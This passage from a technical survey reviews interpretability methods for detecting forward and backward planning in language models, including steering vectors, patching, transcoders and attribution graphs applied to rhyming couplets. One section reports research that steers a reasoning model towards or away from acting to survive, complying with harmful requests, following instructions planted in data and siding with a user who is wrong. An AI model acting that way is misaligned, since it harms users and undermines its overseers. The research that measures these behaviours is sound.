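The effect of removing a direction depends on the centre $\mu$. Zou and colleagues project the direction out completely, which corresponds to $\mu = 0$. In this example, the average "-ick" line lies at 0 along $d$ and the average "-ain" line at 5, so removing the direction this way makes any line look like "-ick". *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the directions that separate languages, includes a centre in its formula. With the centre halfway between the two averages, the result favours neither rhyme.

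### Strength, layer and position

A difference of means has a natural scale, since a strength of 1 moves the average source line to the average target line. Maar and colleagues found that 1.5 or 2 worked more consistently, perhaps because extra strength makes up for errors in the estimated direction. They chose 1.5, as Ma and Rui later did. A probe's weights can also serve as a steering vector, but they have no such scale, and in one of Maar and colleagues' examples the strength had to be 400.

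The best layer for adding a steering vector depends on the property being steered. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed that a vector can be made from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They also added a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL at different layers. It had an effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and was less effective at later layers. At layer 6, over 90% of the generated texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

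In tests for planning, the most important choice is which positions to steer. Many steering experiments add the vector at every token the model writes. That can change the rhyme, but the vector is still being added when the model chooses the last word, so the experiment doesn't show that the model prepared the rhyme earlier. If the experimenter steers only one position before the second line begins, the effect has to reach the rhyme through the keys and values stored at that position or through the words in between.

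Steering tests whether a model represents a property in a similar way across many examples, which patching doesn't test. A patch can work because of a peculiarity of one source line, while a vector averaged over many lines has to work on lines not used to compute it. However, the averaged vector is less tailored to each input. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Zou and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 42.4% with one fixed direction. Vectors that they computed for each question, from a pair of contrasting prompts, raised it to 54.0% but took over three times as much computation.

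Steering also usually needs more data than patching. Ma and Rui used activations from 1,000 prompts to make their steering vectors, but needed only five pairs of prompts for patching. But Maar and colleagues found that the most capable Gemma3 models could be steered well with a few examples per rhyme, or even one pair. Such small samples are risky for broader traits. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors for a chatbot's behaviour varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 examples, but were nearly identical between samples of 200 to 500.

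### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues ran the broadest steering study of planning so far, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". The researchers used 85 lines per family to make the steering vectors and 20 for testing. They replaced a family's lines when too many ended in the same word, and steering worked better with the more balanced data.

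They steered the model from one rhyme family to another, using 20 ordered pairs of families. For each pair, they added the vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and sampled 50 versions of the second line for each test prompt. They kept the layer and position that worked best, which may make the reported rates slightly too high.

One prompt was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "-ight" rhyme, it produced "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ from the word after "above" onward, well before the rhyme.

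Steering at the last word worked in every model. The steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming.

Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of forward planning, but steering the last word resembles editing the prompt. In the early layers, where it typically worked, the activation at "wing" has to represent the word itself. If steering makes "wing" look like a word ending in "-ight", even a model that never plans will attend back to it at the end of the second line and pick up the new sound. The success of last-word steering in all 23 models therefore shows that they use the sound of the first line, but it reveals little about whether they choose the rhyme in advance. The evidence for planning has to come from the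 words between "wing" and the rhyme.

### Regenerating the last word

The regeneration test checks whether those words lead to the rhyme. The model fills in the last word without seeing the first line and without steering, even if the line came from a steered run. For the steered line above, the model would see only "Soaring above bathed in a golden".

Let $r(G \mid F)$ be the share of new last words in family $G$ when the model originally wrote the line to rhyme with family $F$. Some rhymes come up by chance, so Maar and colleagues compare the share for the intended family with the average for the other nine:

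$$r(F \mid F) \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{1}{9}\sum_{G \neq F} r(G \mid F)$$

In every model, the intended rhyme family appeared more often than expected by chance. Lines from steered runs also led to the new rhyme about as often as lines from ordinary runs led to the original one.

This test gives better evidence of backward planning than a changed rhyme does. Deleting the first line also deletes the token where the experimenter added the vector, so the model can't attend to the original rhyme or use the steered activation. Any remaining preference for "-ight" comes from the words of the second line. However, a model that chooses its rhyme late can still pass the test.

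To see how early steering has an effect, Maar and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering at each position of the same second line. They counted the positions where the most probable token changed, and those where the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded 1:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities without steering and $Q$ the probabilities with it. Steering Gemma3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" in one couplet changed the most probable token after the opening word "Now" from "it" to "all". Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally showed more such changes, though the point where the first change occurred depended much less on size.

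A word changed by steering doesn't necessarily help set up the rhyme, because the vector may carry other information or simply disturb the model. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models through sparse features and compared the effect with that of random sampling. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering changed the second line earlier than sampling did, but in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion it made no more difference than sampling.

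The evidence for planning in the smallest models therefore comes mostly from the regeneration test. The planning that Maar and colleagues found can fairly be called "universal" if planning includes any tendency to write words that suit the coming rhyme, but not if it means choosing the rhyme before the line begins.

### Articles and verbs in question answering

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They made each vector from 13 questions per noun and tested it on five others, plus seven neutral questions per pair. When they steered from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a", all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. The noun they steered towards also appeared more often, but on questions that clearly pointed to the other noun, it appeared much less often than it did on questions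 that asked for it.

The models therefore changed the article before writing the noun, as backward planning would predict. However, the vector comes from comparing questions that lead to "an" with questions that lead to "a", and the article comes only a few tokens after the question. The vector could encode the article as well as the noun, in which case a change in both wouldn't show that the noun determined the article.

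A small experiment on Gemma3 27B gets closer to separating the two. In one prompt, the researchers asked how many keys were left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began the answer with "Now there", so the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number. When they steered the model towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the change of verb can't explain the change of answer.

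This example worked unusually well. Across all test questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. Steering in the other direction produced "are" 52.8% of the time but never changed the answer to 3. A vector that mostly encoded singular or plural rather than the answer would have this effect.

### How the rhyme reaches the second line

Steering at the line break is a better test of planning than steering at the last word, because a line break has no sound of its own. Line-break steering worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. In these models it was slightly less effective than last-word steering, but the steered lines did about as well in the regeneration test. Ma and Rui likewise found an effect in Gemma3 27B and none in Qwen3 32B.

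In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the outputs of two attention heads recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads are in layers 30 and 31, just after layer 27, where the researchers added the vector. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads copy into support for particular words. The researchers chose points in these couplets where steering made a large difference, so the percentages may not hold for typical words. In question answering, a different head, in layer 39, seemed most important.

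Even in the two models where the line break matters, it isn't the only source of the rhyme. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only the line break or only the last word, but it couldn't do the task properly when they blocked both. The regeneration scores were highest when the model could attend to both.

They also tested whether the line break represents a particular word or only a sound, which the patching experiments left open. They made a vector from first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light" and applied it to a line ending in "tight", which rhymes with both. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than the largest changes from steering between rhyme families. The larger model may represent specific words to some extent, but the test used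 only one prompt, and the vectors came from a handful of lines.

### Steering towards a behaviour that hasn't happened yet

Maar and colleagues made their vectors from lines that already contained the rhyme. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that text already containing a behaviour is the wrong place to look for what a model will do next. They distinguish detection features, which respond to a behaviour already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate how likely the behaviour is to appear later.

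They studied six behaviours in four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion weights. When they sampled ten responses per prompt, the behaviour varied across responses for 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. To follow the decision as it formed, they cut each response off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times. They labelled each sentence with the share of completions that showed the behaviour.

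They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from a middle layer's activation at the end of each sentence. The probes were 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on final answers did significantly worse on the reasoning, though the gap narrowed towards the end.

The labels are noisy because each sentence gets only ten completions. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, opening with "Okay" led to compliance 70% of the time and opening with "Alright" 40% of the time. The standard error of that 30-point difference is about 21 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

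Their steering method doesn't change any activations. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, a small neural network scores each one by the predicted behaviour, and the software keeps the one with the highest or lowest score. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 4.3% | 26.3% | 77.3% |
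| Seeking wealth | 5.0% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
| Acting to survive | 33.0% | 50.3% | 69.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 35.7% | 48.3% | 72.3% |
| Following instructions planted in data | 72.7% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| Siding with a user who is in the wrong | 33.3% | 69.8% | 88.0% |

The researchers compared sentence selection with adding a difference-of-means vector at every token. In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the two methods had about equally strong effects when the researchers limited the vector to strengths that spoiled fewer than 10% of responses. The vector made the text less fluent, as measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 for sentence selection. On gpt-oss-20b, vectors had stronger effects for three behaviours but broke nearly all the responses for the other three. Sentence selection also made 18% of that model's responses unusable when the researchers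 steered it towards seeking wealth.

Kortukov and colleagues suggest that prediction features capture a model's intentions. But using a good predictor to choose sentences would work even if the model never used the features the predictor reads. A predictor that saw only the text might also do well, and they compared their probes only with random guessing and the average label. For planning research, the more useful lesson is to label prompts by what the model goes on to write. An experimenter could group prompts of the same kind by these labels, make a vector from activations recorded before the model writes the labelled text, and add that vector at a single early position to test the prediction features causally.

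### When steering will work

A steering experiment that has no effect may mean that the model has no plan, or only that the vector is poor. Braun and colleagues tested vectors for 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The vectors worked on average, but they pushed about a third of answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

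They also found that differently worded training prompts could produce vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well. So a vector that works may not be the model's own representation of the concept.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several ways to predict success from the training activations alone. The best was a ratio of signal to noise, which divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the two groups:

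$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_a) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_b)}$$

In the three-number example, the squared length is 25 and the variances are 5 and 2, so the ratio is about 3.6. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio's correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76. In simulated data with a known true direction, a higher ratio usually meant that the vector was closer to that direction. The tests on real models used only multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear how well the ratio would predict the effect of steering on a rhyme several words away.

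In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested free text on a much larger scale. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion weights towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They computed the steering vectors from differences of means and from probes, and applied them at many strengths, which produced 1.4 million responses. A language model labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the text was incoherent, and successful if it answered the prompt and included the concept.

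As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The useful range varied greatly between concepts. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than broader ones such as asking a clarifying question.

Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the first six tokens. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering, measured how the activations differed at several layers, and trained an ensemble of decision trees on these differences. For difference-of-means vectors, the macro-F1 score, which weights the three outcomes equally, was about 0.8 on new prompts and 0.7 on new concepts. Over-steering was easiest to recognise, while successes were often misclassified as under-steering. Using the predictions to decide which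 strengths to try first achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search with about 11% of the generated tokens.

Their vectors acted on every new token, so the early signs of success may differ when an experimenter steers only one position before a line begins. But the same three outcomes are useful for couplets. If the line is coherent but keeps the old rhyme, the experimenter can try a higher strength, and if it is incoherent, a lower one. Failure to produce the new rhyme is stronger evidence against a planning site if the experimenter has tried strengths ranging from no effect to incoherence, and if the same procedure works at another position, as it did at the last word in Qwen3 32B.

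## Tracing planned words through sparse features

Patching and steering can show that the line break in Gemma-3-27B affects the rhyme, but they reveal little about whether the line break holds a sound, a set of candidate words or one particular word. To find out, the experimenter can break activations down into sparse features, which each tend to stand for a single concept, see which features are present, and trace how they influence one another and the output. The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from this method. While writing a couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line.

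### Breaking activations into concepts

Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection:

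$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ typically sets negative values to zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, but nearly all its entries are zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A typical training loss is

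$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive.

A transcoder uses the same two equations, but it learns to reconstruct an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for tracing mechanisms because an autoencoder's features are combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to work out how one feature affects another. Transcoder features replace those neurons, and a researcher can then calculate the connection between two features from their directions.

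To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens its direction promotes. To test the label, they change the feature's value from $z$ to $z'$ and add the difference to the MLP's output:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

This is a form of steering in which the direction comes from an auxiliary model trained on general text, so researchers don't have to collect labelled couplets for each rhyme.

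### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph links the words of a prompt, through features, to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
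3. Freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had in that run.
4. Starting from the output token, calculate how much each earlier feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature.
5. Discard the parts that have little influence on the output, and group the remaining features by meaning.

Freezing makes the connections linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the connection to a target $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

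$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The edges into a target node add up to its input before the function $f$ is applied. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a diagram of a few labelled boxes reflects a good deal of human judgment.

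Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from layer $\ell'$ can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder tends to give simpler graphs, but it takes more compute to train. It may also make a mechanism appear to have fewer steps than it does, since a single feature can reproduce what the model does over several layers. When an 18-layer model ran entirely on its largest transcoder, without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of a set of test prompts. Adding the error terms closes this gap, but no one can interpret them.

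The other big omission is how the attention patterns are computed, since the graph treats them as frozen. A graph can show that a head carried information about "fright" to the line break, but not why the head attended to "fright". Rhyming depends on attending to an earlier word, so the graph leaves a substantial part of the mechanism unexplained.

A graph describes the substitute model, so it provides only hypotheses about the real one. To test these, researchers have to change the features in the real model and see what it writes.

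### "Rabbit" at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

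Much of the graph for "rabbit" ran through the line break, six words earlier. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with the sound of "grab it" and the carrot combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

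Interventions at the line break supported this. According to Nainani and colleagues, suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at each token, and it changed the final word only when applied at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

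Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, with the model choosing a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This is evidence of both forward and backward planning, with the same representation involved in each.

The largest test covered 25 randomly chosen poems. The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With so few poems, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 85%. The word's position at the end of the line suggests that the injection did more than steer the text toward a topic, which could have put the word anywhere in the line. The injected words also didn't rhyme with most of the first lines, so in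 this model the line break can determine a particular word and not only a sound.

The lines varied in how well they led up to their endings. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" lead up to the last word. In a limerick about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", which could have ended in almost any adjective.

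The couplet shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other words or the model didn't plan them. Across all the behaviours they studied, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and the published cases come from that quarter.

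### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen applied the method to five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using a transcoder with 163,840 features for each layer. Most of their experiments used short sentences in which the planned word comes right after an article or verb that has to agree with it. The prompt for "accountant" was a completed example, "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", followed by "Someone who handles financial records is".

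Recall, the share of cases in which a model chose the required word, depended heavily on size:

| Model | "a" when required | "an" when required | "is" when the answer is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Above 0.8 | 0 | Fails |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Above 0.8 | 0 | Fails |
| Qwen3-4B | Above 0.8 | Intermediate | Just below chance |
| Qwen3-8B | Above 0.8 | Intermediate, higher than 4B | Perfect |
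| Qwen3-14B | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Perfect |

In Qwen3-14B's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting were active at "is". They fed into features that promoted words starting with "acc", and both groups activated features that promoted the article. The accounting features seemed to represent the word in any context, not just in planning.

To test these links, Hanna and Ameisen automatically selected the features at "is" that either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of their ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had failed.

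A change in the article could still have a trivial explanation. The direction for "accountant" might resemble the direction that promotes "an", and the feature would then raise the score for "an" without any intermediate step. To isolate this direct effect, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions with all the model's other features frozen.

A toy model shows what this control does. Let $a$ be the activation of the "accountant" feature and $s$ the activation of a feature that promotes "an":

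$$s = \max(0,\, 2a - 1), \qquad \text{logit}(\text{an}) - \text{logit}(\text{a}) = -2 + 0.1a + s$$

The $-2$ is the model's habit of writing "a", and $0.1a$ is the direct effect. In the first three rows of the table the model starts out right, and in the last three it starts out wrong:

| Run | $a$ | $s$ | Logit difference | Article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong plan | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | an |
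| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | a |
| Set to zero, $s$ frozen | 0 | 3 | 1.0 | an |
| Weak plan | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | a |
| Multiplied by five | 5 | 9 | 7.5 | an |
| Multiplied by five, $s$ frozen | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | a |

The Qwen3 results followed this pattern, though less clearly. Setting the planning features to zero hurt performance on "an" sentences, and multiplying them by five greatly improved it. With the other features frozen, zeroing the planning features did less harm and multiplying them hurt about as often as it helped, so most of their influence passed through later features. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help, but zeroing them occasionally hurt performance.

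Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that required "a". The models write "a" by default, so they need a plan only to write "an".

Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got "an" wrong. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have much of the mechanism but don't always activate it strongly enough. The two smallest models rarely had any active planning features.

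The mechanism did not carry over well to Spanish. Recall of the feminine article "la" never exceeded 0.6, and interventions had little effect, because the models had few features for the planned nouns. The few they had responded to the English word, which has no gender. The results were better in Chinese, where nouns need a measure word, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that required different measure words. When they replaced one sentence's noun features with another's, the measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases, with larger models generally doing better. Direct effects accounted for about half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

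When Hanna and Ameisen wrote the wrong verb ("is" or "are") into the text, the smaller models still gave the right number, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B often changed the number to agree with the verb. Gemma-3-27B didn't do this in the example that Maar and colleagues tested. In those two Qwen models, the verb and the number evidently influence each other. A model that can change the number to fit the verb has less need to plan, so agreement in the finished text is poor evidence of planning on its own.

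### Qwen3 finds its rhymes late

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, and each model completed the couplets. Qwen3-14B produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The graphs for successful rhymes showed a different process from Haiku's. In a couplet whose lines end in "stayed" and "laid", Qwen3-14B began the second line with little sign of a plan. Partway through, features that mark an approaching line ending became active. The model then attended back to the end of the first line and brought over features for the "-ayed" sound, which led to "laid".

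Because a graph can't explain where heads attend, Hanna and Ameisen tested that step separately. In one experiment, at the end of the first line, they strongly suppressed the features that mark line endings. In another, in the second line, they strongly suppressed the features that mark an approaching ending. All the couplets had rhymed before, but each intervention reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Redirecting the attention of five heads away from the first line's ending also reduced accuracy, but by less. Amplifying the "approaching the end" features early in the second line made the models rhyme more than two tokens sooner, and sometimes several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

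This agrees with what Ma and Rui found by patching the line break in Qwen3-32B, which had almost no effect on the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen then tried to swap the rhyme by multiplying the original rhyme's features by −3 and another rhyme's features by 7 at the end of the first line. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They count this as forward planning, but the test has the same weakness as steering the last word with a difference of means, because a model that only looks back late in the next line would also switch rhymes.

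The evidence for backward planning was weaker still, since the steered lines did not clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach. When Hanna and Ameisen stopped steering, models still ended these lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with close to 100% for the original lines. The drop could mean that steering had produced words less suited to the old rhyme, but the comparison is inflated because the researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed to begin with.

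### Planning a phrase instead of a line

In a small minority of Qwen3's couplets, the graph contained a feature for a specific upcoming word. These words often needed a few other words before them. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

To test whether such features shape the words before the target, Hanna and Ameisen amplified them by a factor of three, five or seven while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. Amplifying the "night" feature changed one continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

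These phrases suit their targets, so they look like small backward plans. An output counted as successful if it contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to the target. Even in Qwen3-14B, only about 10% of outputs met all three criteria. Too much amplification made the model repeat the target or put it where it didn't belong. People judged the adaptation on 100 examples per model because Claude's judgments of it had proved unreliable. Researchers found the features in couplets but forced them on in a neutral story, so the effects seen here may differ from what the features do in couplets.

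### An automated search in Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues started from a few prompts and studied their graphs by hand. Nainani and colleagues wanted a procedure that could label many outputs as planned or improvised. Their two criteria, future-token encoding and precursor influence, apply to one feature at one layer and position, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each. A 100-token text therefore has about 42 million combinations to check. The pipeline narrows them down in stages:

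1. For the next token, find a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when all the others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep those that encode a future token, and group the ones at the same layer and position that promote the same token. A group has about 50 members.
3. Suppress each group as a whole and regenerate the text to test for precursor influence. Groups that pass are candidates for planning.
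4. Work backwards through the positions where the group is active to find the earliest feature that the plan needs.
5. Check the remaining features for improvisation.

The researchers ran the pipeline on the first 60 problems the instruction-tuned model solved in a set of basic Python exercises. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36. Results can also vary between tokens of the same program. In a program for tetrahedral numbers, which was labelled as planning, the researchers couldn't tell whether a feature for an opening bracket was part of a plan, because suppressing it made the model repeat "the".

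The pipeline found only improvisation in Gemma on the carrot couplet, where Haiku had planned. Two groups of features led Gemma to write "habit", one for sounds such as "et" and one for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The two groups combined at the last word, much as Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected of Haiku.

The earliest positions the pipeline reports need some caution. For the program that computes tetrahedral numbers, it traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find", more than 160 tokens earlier. But "find" is the 18th token of the prompt, and in the template it comes before the kind of number is named. Activations can't depend on later words, so that feature could not have encoded a plan for this formula. The feature was also in the model's first layer, where features mostly reflect the current word and simple context. Suppressing it probably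 disturbed something the program needed, which is enough to pass both tests.

When asked to build the largest number from a list of digits, the tuned model prepared to sort the list, while the untuned model prepared to call "max" and failed. Suppressing the tuned model's sorting plan made it write the same failed program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans but doesn't create its ability to plan.

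That seems right, but they selected problems that the tuned model had solved, so the untuned model could only tie or do worse. Hanna and Ameisen did not select problems this way in their agreement tasks, and the effect of tuning varied by task. Untuned Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion weights were slightly better at "an", while tuned ones were much better at "is". The "an" task resembles ordinary text, and the "is" task involves arithmetic, which tuning emphasises.

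### What features cost and what they add

| | Patching | Steering with averages | Sparse features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed in advance | A few matched pairs of prompts | Groups of examples for each property | A trained autoencoder or transcoder |
| Shows best | Where information has an effect | Whether a shared direction changes the target | Which concepts are active and how they connect |
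| Main weakness | Copies everything at a position | The vector may carry other properties | Concepts without a feature are invisible |

Once transcoders exist, tracing takes little compute. Hanna and Ameisen could produce a graph in seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and in a minute or two for the one with 14 billion weights. They estimate that all their experiments take about a day on one high-end Nvidia H200 GPU and need about three terabytes of disk space. Steering is also cheap. Maar and colleagues spent roughly $600 to $800 on computing, according to their project report on Manifund, a research-funding site.

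Most of the compute goes into training the transcoders, sometimes on billions of tokens, and this limits which models researchers can study. The available Qwen3 transcoders only covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, so Hanna and Ameisen could test the 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour but not trace its features.

Features also take a lot of interpretation, but they can reveal content that nobody thought to look for. Patching with "fright" and "fear" would not have shown that Haiku had two candidate endings, and a steering vector for "-ight" can't reveal a plan for "habit".

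This advantage may be unusually large for rhymes. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for other tasks in which features could locate prolepsis, meaning early, irrevocable commitment. The models had dedicated features for rhyme sounds but not for types of code or cooking terms, so the method couldn't find planning sites for those. The paper notes that the models might still plan in those areas. Experimenters studying a coding agent may therefore do better to start with patching or a purpose-made direction, then use features to help interpret any effect they find.

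### Evidence from newer models

Anthropic has since repeated the carrot experiment on a much more capable model, using a method that describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

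At the line break after "grab it", the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and took the difference $\Delta$ as a steering direction, which they added at the line break only:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

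At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also replaced the carrots, so it tested a change of theme together with a change of ending.

The explanations are unreliable. One explanation for this couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

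A second Anthropic method looks directly for words that a model may write later. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last one. It measures how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, then averages over a thousand prompts:

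$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns final activations into token scores. The formula, which leaves out a rescaling step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. The list includes only single-token words, and it is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

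Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the planned rhyme appears in these lists at the start of a line of verse, and that swapping it for another word changes the whole line. Removing the most active of these word directions throughout the text reduced Claude's rhyming to below the level of a much smaller model, while its prose stayed fluent. The swap is the stronger evidence because it replaces a word the model had already chosen. Adding a direction chosen for its tendency to produce a word later should make that word more likely even if the model had no plan. The removal also damaged multi-step reasoning and summarising, so its effect isn't specific to rhyme. Anthropic gives no success rate for the couplets.

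Most evidence about Google's models comes from its open ones. Maar and colleagues found a sparse feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds both to words ending in "-ight" and to the line break. This is consistent with their success in steering that model at the line break.

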